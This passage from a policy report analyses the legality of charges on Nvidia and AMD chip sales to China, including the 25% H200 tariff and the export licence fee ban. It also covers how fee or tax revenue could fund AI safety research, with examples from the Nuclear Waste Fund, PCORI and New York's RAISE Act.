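The 15% request conflicted almost directly with the ban. Trump told reporters that he wanted Nvidia to pay because "I'm giving you a release" from the restrictions. One possible defence is that the payment was a deal separate from the licences. According to a BIS official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, the licences didn't list the payment as a condition, and some of the bureau's lawyers had learned of it from the press. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing in the Biden administration, thought the legal authority was unclear even for a side deal.

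The 25% tariff is a harder case. On 12 January 2026, several members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask how he would collect the 25% despite the fee ban (Office of Representative Amo, 2026). Two days later, Trump signed the tariff proclamation, which formally answered the question by basing the charge on a trade statute.

Critics argue that the words "in connection with" are broad enough to cover a fee collected under another law. The administration announced the licences and the payment together and put both into effect on the same day. In Dong's view, the government only moved collection of the fee from licensing to customs.

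The government can reply that the ban covers only charges for applications. BIS can receive, study and refuse an application without anyone paying the tariff, which is due only if the exporter brings chips into the country. On this reading, Congress meant to stop BIS from charging to process applications and left the president's tariff powers alone. The wording plausibly supports that interpretation, but accepting it would make the ban very easy to avoid. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban.

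A challenger would also have trouble getting a court to enforce the ban against BIS, because the 2018 act shields most of the bureau's decisions from ordinary judicial review. Dong argues that courts can still step in when an agency breaks a clear and specific statutory prohibition. Such claims rarely succeed, and the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Constitutional claims are easier to bring because the act doesn't block them.

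### The power to "adjust imports"

The president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so a statute must authorize the 25% charge. Section 232 lets him "adjust the imports" of an article once the Commerce Secretary finds that those imports threaten national security.

The leading case concerns oil import fees. President Nixon began replacing import quotas with fees in 1973, starting at 10.5 cents a barrel for crude, and President Ford later added as much as $2. Eight states, ten utility companies and a congressman sued, arguing that Section 232 allowed only direct limits such as quotas. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fees, but it called its decision limited and warned that it hadn't approved every measure with "even a remote impact on imports".

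The oil fees made foreign oil more expensive so that Americans would import less of it. The H200 tariff can't do much to reduce imports, because the accompanying testing rule brings more foreign chips into the country than would otherwise come.

Courts have usually given presidents wide discretion under Section 232. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court upheld Trump's decision to double the tariff on Turkish steel. But the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and the Congressional Research Service thinks this may weaken their deference on tariffs. The Commerce Department hadn't published the report behind the chip tariff by March 2026, which made it hard to check whether its findings supported taxing chips on their way to China.

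### What *Learning Resources* changed

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, lets the president "regulate" imports and exports in a declared emergency. Trump used it to impose much larger tariffs on goods from most of the world. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports doesn't include the power to tax them.

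The majority rejected the government's argument that a president who may ban imports may also take the milder step of taxing them. It considered a tax different in kind from a ban, and said the government couldn't point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The usual defence of charging for export licences, that officials who are free to refuse a sale should be free to allow it at a price, is very similar. BIS's authority to control exports therefore probably wouldn't let it charge for them, even if Congress repealed the fee ban and put nothing in its place.

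The majority also relied on the Export Clause. IEEPA covers imports and exports in the same phrase, so reading "regulate" to include "tax" would have let the president tax exports, making the law partly unconstitutional. This reasoning makes it very unlikely that a president could use emergency powers to charge for chip exports.

The ruling left Section 232 in place. The majority noted that Section 232 mentions duties and lets the president take the action he "deems necessary", while IEEPA does neither. But the majority declined to extend the oil decision further, and it didn't consider the chip tariff.

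Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear permission from Congress for executive decisions of great economic or political importance. The other three thought it unnecessary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The doctrine probably adds little to the case against the chip tariff, because the sums involved are much smaller. The government had credited the emergency tariffs with projected deficit savings of $4 trillion, while 25% of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales in its best quarter would be $600 million.

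### Why the question may never reach a court

Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue, because they bear the cost, but they have little reason to. If a court struck down the charge, the government could stop issuing the licences, and the companies are better off keeping 75% of their sales revenue than losing all of it. A Cato Institute commentary suggested that they might also fear retribution. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, told Export Compliance Daily in August 2025 that he didn't expect the two companies to sue, but that other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

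By contrast, many exporters challenged the harbour tax. According to Government Executive (1998), about 4,000 cases were waiting in the trade court when the Supreme Court heard the shoe company's claim, and the ruling cost the federal budget about $250 million a year. Those exporters needed no special permission to ship shoes, so they could sue without risking their business.

Anyone else who sues must first show standing. This means a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a court ruling would probably repair. Dong lists many candidates, including:

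- Chinese chipmakers that compete with Nvidia
- cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers
- AI developers that compete with the Chinese buyers
- American customers waiting for scarce chips
- states that tax Nvidia's profits

Most of them would struggle to meet the last requirement. Suppose a cloud company loses Chinese customers because they can now buy H200s. The licences caused that loss, and the charge only made the chips more expensive. If a court removed the charge and BIS kept issuing licences, the cloud company would be worse off. Dong argues that Trump wouldn't have granted the licences without the money, so the licences and the charge should be struck down together. That may well be true, but a court would have to accept a prediction about what the administration would do next.

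States have a clearer claim to injury, because the charge lowers Nvidia's taxable profit and so their tax revenue, but the amounts are small. Even if the tariff had taken the full $600 million in Nvidia's best quarter, and California could tax a tenth of the company's profits at its 8.84% rate, the state would have lost about $5 million. It would also have gained some tax from the profits on the sales. Chinese buyers could argue that the charge raises their prices, but they are unlikely to challenge the arrangement that lets them buy the chips. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November 2026 makes it even harder for anyone to show an imminent injury.

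An importer that has paid the tariff could still seek a refund from the Court of International Trade, the specialist court for tariff disputes, and generally has two years to file. Nvidia could pay now and sue later, once it no longer needed the licences. A refund would be a problem for a research programme that had already spent the money.

### The shareholder suit and the bill in Congress

Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026, the day Trump signed the tariff proclamation. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements to pay the government a share of chip sales (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). But they asked only for company records, not for the court to cancel the charge. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records to investigate possible wrongdoing, often as a first step towards a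 larger suit against directors.

There was no public sign of a ruling by early December 2026. Teter's testimony that Nvidia never paid the 15% removes part of the complaint, but it doesn't cover the tariff on H200s. The shareholders would also find it hard to show that the company lost money by paying for access to profitable sales. The ban on licence fees applies to the government, so Nvidia wouldn't obviously break it by paying.

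An Intel investor went further in March 2026 and sued over a different deal, Intel's sale of a 10% stake to the government. The suit seeks money from Intel's leaders for the sale and names the Commerce Department as a defendant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). A similar suit against Nvidia's directors might bring the legality of the chip charge before a judge, but only as part of an argument about how they ran the company.

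In November 2025, House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Raja Krishnamoorthi tried to add a remedy by introducing the BIS License Fee Prohibition Act. The bill would bar the government from collecting or committing money from any fee connected with an export licence, and would require it to return any such money to the licence holder, according to Kamlager-Dove's office in *Kamlager-Dove, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025).

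The bill doesn't appear to have become law, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. It would rule out using such fees for safety research. But its sponsors wrote it before the 25% tariff existed, and courts might have to decide whether the tariff is connected with a licence.

### What arms exporters pay

The State Department already charges companies that export weapons. Unlike BIS, it has clear permission from Congress to do so, because the Arms Export Control Act requires manufacturers and exporters of military goods to register with the government and pay a fee.

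Since January 2025 the basic fee has been $3,000 a year, or $4,000 for a company that has recently received up to five licence approvals. Each approval beyond five adds $1,100. A company with 25 approvals pays $26,000, whether its licences cover spare parts or missiles. The department caps the fee for companies whose licences cover very little trade.

These fees are much like the tobacco stamp, since they mostly don't depend on the value of the goods and they help pay for the office that handles the licences. Manufacturers must register even if they never export, so the basic fee is hard to describe as a tax on exports. The $1,100 charge for each extra approval is more open to legal challenge, because it depends directly on export licences. No court seems to have ruled on it, but a fixed charge that roughly matches the cost of reviewing an application should be fairly safe from being struck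 down.

BIS couldn't copy the system on its own. A general 1952 law lets federal agencies charge for services, and the Supreme Court has read it to allow fees for specific benefits but not broader charges that amount to taxes. The 2018 ban is more specific, so it would override that law for export licences. Congress would have to amend the ban or create a separate registration fee for chip exporters.

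### Which designs carry the least legal risk?

| Design | Main legal problem | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage of export sales, agreed privately | No statute authorises it, and the licence fee ban probably forbids it | Very high |
| 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States | Probably an export tax in substance, and a doubtful use of Section 232 | High |
| Percentage of sales exported from US soil, enacted by Congress | The Export Clause still forbids it | Very high |
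| Cost-based fee authorised by Congress | The fee must match a service to the exporter | Low |
| General tax on all chip sales, enacted by Congress | It must not fall on chips already on their way abroad | Low |

A charge can stay in force for some time despite a "high" legal risk rating. The 25% tariff has been in force for nearly a year, and nobody with clear standing to sue seems to want to end it.

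A cost-based fee is easy to defend but could pay for very little safety research. It could cover reviewing applications, checking chips or inspecting the data centres that receive them. Research on keeping AI models under control isn't a service to a chip exporter, and adding the cost of that research to the fee would start to turn the fee into a tax.

Congress could spend the revenue from a general tax on any purpose it chose, including safety research. The main difficulty is deciding when the tax is due. As the cheese and baseball cases show, Congress could tax a chip when it leaves an American factory, even if the chip later goes abroad, but not when it is sold for export. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a tax on all of them would fall largely on imports, which Congress may tax freely. Congress could also lawfully tax chip companies' overall profits, including what they earn in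 China.

A tax can survive on imports after it is struck down on exports. An importer called Thomson later argued that the shoe ruling had ended the harbour tax on imports too, which the Department of Justice disputed in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The claim failed, and customs still collects the tax on imports.

Congress might have more freedom to tax chips that never enter the United States. If Nvidia shipped H200s directly from Taiwan to China, a tax on those sales would arguably escape the Export Clause, because the chips would not be exported from any state. The Supreme Court would have to accept that reading, and BIS would have to drop its requirement that the chips be tested in the United States.

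## How could fee money reach safety research without a yearly vote in Congress?

Congress would have to pass one law that lets a research body spend the money every year without a new vote. It hasn't done so for the charge on chip sales to China. That money goes into the Treasury's general fund with most other federal income. No known bill or official plan would reserve it for AI safety research, other AI research or BIS enforcement.

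Collecting money for a purpose is much easier than getting it spent. Nuclear power companies paid the US government billions of dollars for a waste storage site that it never built, and the fund now holds about $51 billion. By contrast, a medical research fund that can spend without a yearly vote in Congress has paid for hundreds of studies. But such a fund may add little if Congress cuts its other support for the same research.

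### Where the money goes now

The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated the money by law. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which dates from 1849, stops agencies from getting around this by spending what they collect before it reaches the Treasury. An agency must pay the money into the general fund unless another law lets the agency keep it. Kosar (2016), in testimony to the House, quoted the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, as saying that after that "it takes an appropriation to get it out".

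Exceptions are narrow. In 2004 the agency that then regulated the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac asked to keep some money it had collected from outside litigants. Congress had given the agency its own fund, but GAO decided these payments still belonged in the general fund.

The 25% charge on H200s is a tariff, which Congress treats as revenue, like a tax. Fees, rents and fines count as "nonrevenue" collections (Saturno 2022, *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*). Money from both normally goes to the general fund. Tariff bills must start in the House and go through the House Ways and Means and Senate Finance committees, while fee bills can start in either chamber and go to whichever committee handles the subject.

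Even if a bill calls a charge a fee, the House may treat it as revenue if it could raise more than the service costs, or if the payers have little connection to whoever benefits. A charge on chip exporters to pay for research on controlling AI models would probably count as revenue for both reasons. If the Senate started such a bill, the House could send it back.

Money in the general fund doesn't raise any agency's budget. If customs collected $600 million on H200s (25% of Nvidia's licensed sales in its best quarter), the Treasury would need to borrow $600 million less, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could still spend only what Congress had already given it. BIS also depends on Congress, even though its own rules make the tariff on these chips possible. President Trump asked Congress to give the bureau $303 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Axios.

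### Plans for the chip money

When the 15% deal became public in August 2025, the administration hadn't decided how to use the money, according to a Financial Times report (cited in Jackson, 2025, *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue*). Treasury Secretary Bessent soon told Bloomberg that it would pay down the national debt, and hinted that taxpayers might get some of it later (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a ‘model’*). In practice, his plan needed no new law, because while the government runs a deficit, any income without another use reduces what it has to borrow.

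The question was still open in January 2026. The members of Congress who asked the Commerce Secretary how he could lawfully collect the 25% also asked how the government would use it. They wanted an answer by 27 January (Office of Representative Amo).

The closest thing to an earmark is in the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026. The bill would pay people who report export control violations between 10% and 30% of any resulting fine. Fines from cases that depend on such reports would go into a new fund, which the Commerce Department could use "without further appropriation". After paying the whistleblowers, the department could spend the rest on enforcing export controls.

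On a $100 million fine, the whistleblower would get $10 million to $30 million, and up to $90 million would remain for running the scheme and for enforcement. BIS couldn't build much of a reserve, because unspent money would return to the general fund at the end of each fiscal year, except for money set aside for awards still owed. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, predicts that the scheme would pay for itself. It cites a similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

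The bill wouldn't affect the 25% charge or fund safety research. But it shows that senators will let the department that houses BIS spend export-control money without a yearly vote, at least when the money comes from lawbreakers.

### One vote instead of many

Congress can remove the need for yearly votes in several ways, and each of them starts with a law:

| Route | What Congress must enact | Example |
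| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees that an agency keeps | Permission to charge the fee and to spend the proceeds | Immigration fees for faster processing |
| Permanent appropriation | A sum, or a share of some receipts, that becomes available every year | 30% of customs receipts for farm and food programmes |
| Trust fund | An account, a source of income for it and permission to spend the balance | Land and Water Conservation Fund since 2020 |
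| Outside body | A lasting appropriation to the body, or a duty on firms to pay it directly | Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute |

Most arrangements that avoid a yearly vote rest on one lasting appropriation, although people often describe them as working "without appropriations". The Constitution requires Congress to authorise spending, but for most purposes it doesn't say how often. The main advantage of a permanent appropriation is that it is politically harder to end. Opponents have to pass a new law, which the president can veto, rather than just block a yearly renewal.

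The 1952 law that lets agencies charge fees for services doesn't let them keep the money, so an agency needs separate permission to keep it. Even when a fee is reserved for one agency, spending it may require a yearly vote. *Observations on Agency Spending Authorities* gives the example of the fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration, which the agency can use only after a further appropriation.

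A **permanent appropriation** already applies to the chip tariff. Since 1935 the Department of Agriculture has received an amount each year equal to 30% of the previous calendar year's customs receipts, through an account called Section 32. If the H200 tariff raised $600 million in 2026, it would add $180 million to the department's appropriation for the 2028 fiscal year.

The phrase "an amount equal to" means that Congress has promised the department a sum calculated from customs receipts, not the particular dollars that importers paid. Congress could just as well promise safety research a fixed $100 million a year with no link to chips. Tying the money to a chip charge helps supporters argue that they have paid for the programme, but that argument is weak for a tariff that already exists. The Treasury is counting on that income, so giving it to researchers would probably be treated as new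 spending under Congress's budget rules.

A federal trust fund is an account within the Treasury. Crediting money to it doesn't give anyone permission to spend that money. The Nuclear Waste Fund had this problem because its fees could be spent only when Congress appropriated them.

Congress can send public money to a nonprofit organisation or require firms to pay one directly. An agency generally can't do either on its own. If a firm owes the government money, an agency that tells it to pay a research charity instead would usually break the Miscellaneous Receipts Act.

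### The Nuclear Waste Fund

A law that took effect in January 1983 made nuclear power companies pay for the permanent disposal of their spent fuel. The fees went into the Nuclear Waste Fund and came to about $750 million a year, according to Cawley (2015). But Congress had to appropriate money from the fund each time before the Department of Energy could spend it, as Bearden (2015) told a House subcommittee in *Nuclear Waste Fund*.

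The budget rules gave Congress a reason not to spend the money. Spending from the fund counts towards the same yearly limits as spending on most other programmes. A committee that had reached its limit would have to cut $1 billion from something else to spend $1 billion of the fees on a waste store, even though the power companies had paid for it. The committee could not use the old fees as an offset, because the government had already counted them as reducing the deficit in the year they arrived.

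The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives these totals from 1983 to September 2025:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Payments from power companies | $21.8 billion |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | $37.3 billion |
| Payments for defence waste, and other | $3.8 billion |
| Spending | $11.5 billion |
| Balance | $51.4 billion |

In fiscal year 2025 the fund gained about $1.9 billion, nearly all of it from interest and investments, and paid out about $14 million. Congress has been releasing about $12 million a year, mainly to maintain the proposed site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and keep it safe, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

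The need for appropriations was only one of the problems. The department spent $7.5 billion on Yucca Mountain and related work, but the project still stalled amid political, scientific and regulatory disputes. Permanent spending authority would not have ended Nevada's opposition. Money for AI safety research should be easier to spend because the research doesn't require a state to accept radioactive waste.

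The government had also promised to start taking the fuel by 31 January 1998. When it didn't, the companies sued, and by 2015 they had received $5.3 billion in damages. That money came from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court awards, so it didn't need a yearly vote as work on the waste store did. The government stopped collecting the fee in May 2014 under a court order. An AI developer that paid for a research programme which never started might well sue too.

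The Land and Water Conservation Fund is a better test of how yearly votes affect spending, because Congress changed the spending rule while the fund's annual income stayed the same. The fund receives $900 million a year, nearly all of it from offshore oil and gas leasing. Between 1965 and 2020, its programmes got the full $900 million or more in only two years, and less than half in most years. More than $22 billion built up unspent. A 2020 law made the yearly deposits available without further appropriation, and the programmes have had $900 million every year since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Great American Outdoors Act (GAOA)* (2026).

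That law fixed the amount of money but did not specify exactly how to spend it. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed to use 43% of the money for overdue maintenance. Congress refused and put more than the president wanted into buying land. A fund for AI safety research would face similar arguments unless its law defined the research tightly. With a loose definition, officials could spend the money on making government chatbots more accurate, for example.

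### A research fund that paid out

Congress set up the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund in 2010 to pay for studies that compare existing medical treatments. In one study, patients with a fracture did about as well on aspirin as on a common injected blood thinner, and were more likely to keep taking the aspirin. Most of the money goes to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a nonprofit outside the government.

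The fund gets its money from a fee on health insurance, which was $3.22 per person covered in fiscal year 2024, and from the Treasury's general fund. It receives the fee revenue minus the income tax that the Treasury loses because of the fee. The U.S. Code's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund* also sets yearly general-fund payments that rise from $275.5 million in 2020 to $399 million in 2029. PCORI can spend its share "without further appropriation".

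By December 2024 PCORI had funded 950 studies, and researchers had completed 584 of them, according to GAO's *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2025). Between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years, PCORI and the health department committed $3.1 billion from the fund. The money therefore reached researchers as Congress intended, but it's less clear how much the research changed medical practice. The health department, which has the job of spreading the findings, had publicised 16 of the studies by March 2025 and helped to put one into practice. PCORI and the researchers also do some of this work.

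Under an unusual provision of the law, if anyone spends the fund's money on something the law doesn't permit, the fund can receive no more money from that date. This gives the fund's supporters in Congress a strong reason to resist attempts to divert the money.

Automatic budget cuts still apply to the fund. OpenOMB's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*, a budget-office schedule that appears to be for 2022, shows 5.7% withheld from both the fee income and the general-fund payment, about $38 million in total. The same schedule released nearly $35 million withheld earlier, so the cuts mostly delayed the money. Expiry is a greater risk. When the fund's original authority ran out in September 2019, Congress passed two short extensions, then renewed it for ten years, until September 2029.

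Sending the money outside the government may matter as much as avoiding yearly votes. A fifth of the fund goes to the health department, mostly for its Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In September 2024 the agency announced a programme worth up to $375 million to get research findings into use, but it had awarded nothing by March 2025. Congress also appropriated $345 million for the agency for the 2026 fiscal year. *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026) reported that by late July 2026 the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants and hadn't issued a new grant in over a year.

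An administration that dislikes a research programme can therefore withhold money from it even when Congress has provided the funds. This would be harder to do to a nonprofit with its own board and a legal right to the money. The head of GAO, who works for Congress, chooses most of PCORI's board members. A safety research body with the same structure would be better protected than a team inside the Commerce Department, but voters would find it harder to hold to account.

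### Does fee money add to research spending?

Suppose a legislature gives an AI safety institute $60 million a year, and a new charge on chip sales brings the institute another $40 million. The effect depends on what the legislature does with its own grant:

| Legislature's response | Grant | Fee money | Total | Extra research money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the grant | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million | $40 million |
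| Cuts it by $30 million | $30 million | $40 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Cuts it by $40 million | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million | None |

Additionality is the share of the fee money that ends up as extra spending. It is 100% if the legislature keeps its grant unchanged, 25% if it cuts the grant by $30 million and zero if it cuts the grant by $40 million. In the last case, the institute can truthfully say that chip sales pay for two-thirds of its work, even though the fee has paid for no additional research. In effect, the fee has paid for whatever the legislature did with the $40 million it saved.

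If chip sales then fell and the fee brought in only $10 million, the institute would have $30 million, half of what it had before the fee began. The legislature might restore the grant, but the institute would again depend on a yearly vote.

The Agriculture Department's share of customs receipts is an example of almost no additionality. The department expected this share, its Section 32 appropriation, to jump from $25 billion in 2026 to nearly $82 billion in 2027 because of the large tariffs of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm and Food Support Under USDA’s Section 32 Account* (2026). But the part that the department keeps for buying farm produce and related programmes rises only with inflation, from $1.76 billion to $1.80 billion. Nearly all the rest goes to school meals and other child nutrition programmes.

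Those programmes will cost about $37 billion in 2027, and they can't legally spend more just because tariffs rose. The department can hold the excess for five years before it returns to the Treasury. If the transfer is too small, the Treasury makes up the difference. Spending on school meals therefore doesn't depend on the size of the transfer, and the extra $180 million from a $600 million chip tariff wouldn't increase it. Refunds of the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down may shrink the $82 billion considerably, but they shouldn't affect the meals.

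The same account was much more useful during the government shutdown of October 2025. The administration used it to move $300 million of Section 232 tariff revenue to WIC, a food programme for mothers and young children, after the programme's yearly appropriation had lapsed. The administration expected the money to keep WIC running for several weeks, according to The Conference Board's *WIC Program Receives $300 Million in Funding from Tariff Revenues*. Permanent money can keep a programme going when Congress fails to act, even if it adds nothing to spending in a normal year. That could help a safety institute keep its staff.

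Congress can make substitution harder. The medical research fund's general-fund payments are fixed in law, so they don't fall when the insurance fee brings in more. A law for AI safety research could go further and release fee money only if the ordinary grant stays at or above its previous level. But a later Congress could repeal that condition, and the condition wouldn't stop lawmakers from skipping an increase they would otherwise have made. If the legislature in the example would have raised its grant to $80 million without the charge, it could keep the grant at $60 million and still meet the condition, even though half of the $40 million in fee money would be replacing public spending.

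## What charges on AI developers have been proposed to pay for safety?

From 1 January 2027, New York will make the largest AI developers pay for a state office that oversees them. The money can cover supervision but probably not AI safety research in general. Charges on computing power, AI output, training data or profits remain proposals, and under most of them the money would go to displaced workers, artists or the general public.

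Fees have funded the regulators of drugs and nuclear power for decades. The drug regulator reviewed drugs much faster after it began charging fees, though there is some evidence that the deadlines attached to those fees made a few approvals less safe. Nuclear fees fund safety research as well as inspections, so they are the closest precedent for what a charge on AI developers might do.

### New York's assessments

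Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's similar law included the charge.

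The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges only "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and normally send the state a summary of certain risk assessments every three months.

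Large developers must also pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size, so the ban matters much more.

The statute sets no rate or ceiling, and it doesn't say what the shares should be proportional to. If the office costs $10 million a year and three developers have revenues of $70 billion, $25 billion and $5 billion, shares based on revenue would be $7 million, $2.5 million and $0.5 million. With equal shares, each developer would pay about $3.3 million, which is more than six times the smallest developer's revenue-based share. The office could also base shares on computing power or the number of models.

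The Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, houses the office and will send the bills. In testimony published by the New York State Assembly, the department told legislators that assessments on the firms it regulates pay for all of its work and that it gets nothing from the state's general fund. *Billing and Assessment Process*, one of its rules for other licensees in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires four quarterly payments based on the estimated budget and a fifth bill that settles the difference from the actual cost. The department may well use the same method for AI developers.

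The first bills are likely to be small. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting head, described the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) as a stand-alone body with the department's support (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and developers had to start registering in November.

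### Supervision or research?

New York's assessments may cover "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act. The office could probably use the money to hire engineers to check a developer's risk assessments, or to commission a study for the annual report on frontier model safety that it must produce from 2028. A university grant for research on making models less deceptive would be much harder to justify, because the act gives the office no duty to advance the science.

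New York funds AI safety research separately from its charge on AI developers. The State University of New York (SUNY) has announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University for "foundational technical research" on the safety, security and transparency of AI. The centre's money comes from a $30 million donation led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million from SUNY, according to Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that its researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results.

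A proposed second version of the act might raise the assessments without changing the rules for them, because they follow the office's costs and the office would have new duties. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October 2026. It would require developers to submit to examiners licensed by the state and would let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use for training, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026).

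The new version would also cover any frontier developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. The current $500 million threshold is based on revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors but no product owes nothing. Such a laboratory would have to pay if the assessments followed the new definition, which seems fairer because a model can be dangerous before it earns any money.

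### Funding clauses in other bills

Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the division in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill a month later.

In early December 2026, Congress was discussing three proposals to regulate frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. It is unclear whether any of them would make developers pay for the regulator. Without a fee clause, it would depend on appropriations, as BIS does.

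A fee would suit some of the three proposals better than others. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An approval is a specific service to one company, so a cost-based fee would be fairly easy to defend. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and Congress could charge each company for the evaluators' time. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so the government would have less work on individual companies to bill for. A charge under that bill would probably be more like New York's, where developers share the cost of the whole office.

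### Five things to charge for

New York's assessments can raise no more than the office costs to run, so paying for a large research programme would take a broader charge. Proposals differ mainly in what the charge is based on.

| Charge on | Who pays | What the state measures | Main ways to avoid it | Usual purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Developers or data-centre owners | Chip-hours or operations | Train abroad or use more efficient methods | General revenue, or slower development |
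| Tokens | Companies that sell AI output | Units of output, or revenue from them | Run a free model on private hardware | Help for displaced workers |
| Training data | Developers | Words, images or recordings used | Use AI-written data or hide sources | Payments to authors or the public |
| Profits | Profitable developers | Taxable profit | Move profits abroad or claim large deductions | General revenue |
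| Exceptional gains | Companies that sign a pledge | Profit relative to world output | Refuse to sign or renegotiate | The common good |

Safety research is not among the usual purposes in the last column. A legislature could still spend the money on research, but it would have to choose that over helping voters who have lost their jobs.

### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest of these to tie to risk, because the most capable models have generally needed the most of it. Laws such as New York's already use it to decide which developers to cover. The big cloud companies also meter it to bill their customers, so a tax office could use existing records.

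The size of a levy on computing depends on whether it is charged per chip-hour or per operation. Performing the 10^26 operations in New York's threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours on H200s running at 40% of their top speed, spread over thousands of chips. At 10 cents per chip-hour, the developer would owe about $7 million. Newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, so a developer using them would owe only about $3 million for the same training run. Charging per operation would remove that difference, but the tax office would then need to know how many operations each chip had performed.

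Developers could train a model in a country with no levy and bring it home as a file. Chips are large, hot and expensive to move, but new data centres can go anywhere with enough electricity. A levy that applied only to training runs above 10^26 operations would also encourage developers to stop just below the threshold or build several smaller models.

Economists have a more basic objection to taxing computing power. It is an input, like steel, and taxes on inputs push companies towards less efficient ways of making the same thing. Economists usually prefer to tax what consumers buy. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the period when AI displaces workers, in which consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. It makes a case for taxing AI systems themselves only at a later stage, when autonomous systems absorb a growing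 share of the economy's resources.

That objection is weaker if training a frontier model puts other people at risk. A pollution tax is meant to discourage pollution, and some people would welcome a computing tax because it would slow AI development. But if the tax did slow development, it would raise less money, and a research programme that depended on it would shrink.

### Tokens

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" in a May 2025 interview with Axios. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. The government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue a company made each time someone used its model, and would redistribute it. Amodei acknowledged that this was against his own economic interest. *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact*, a policy paper Anthropic published in October 2025, lists taxes on computing power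 or token generation as one possible response if AI disrupts the job market.

Despite its name, Amodei's version is a tax on revenue, which works better than a charge per token would. Prices per token vary widely between models. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 1% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but would double the price of one that costs 10 cents. The charge would affect the cheaper model more, though it is probably the less dangerous of the two. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and could use longer tokens to report fewer of them.

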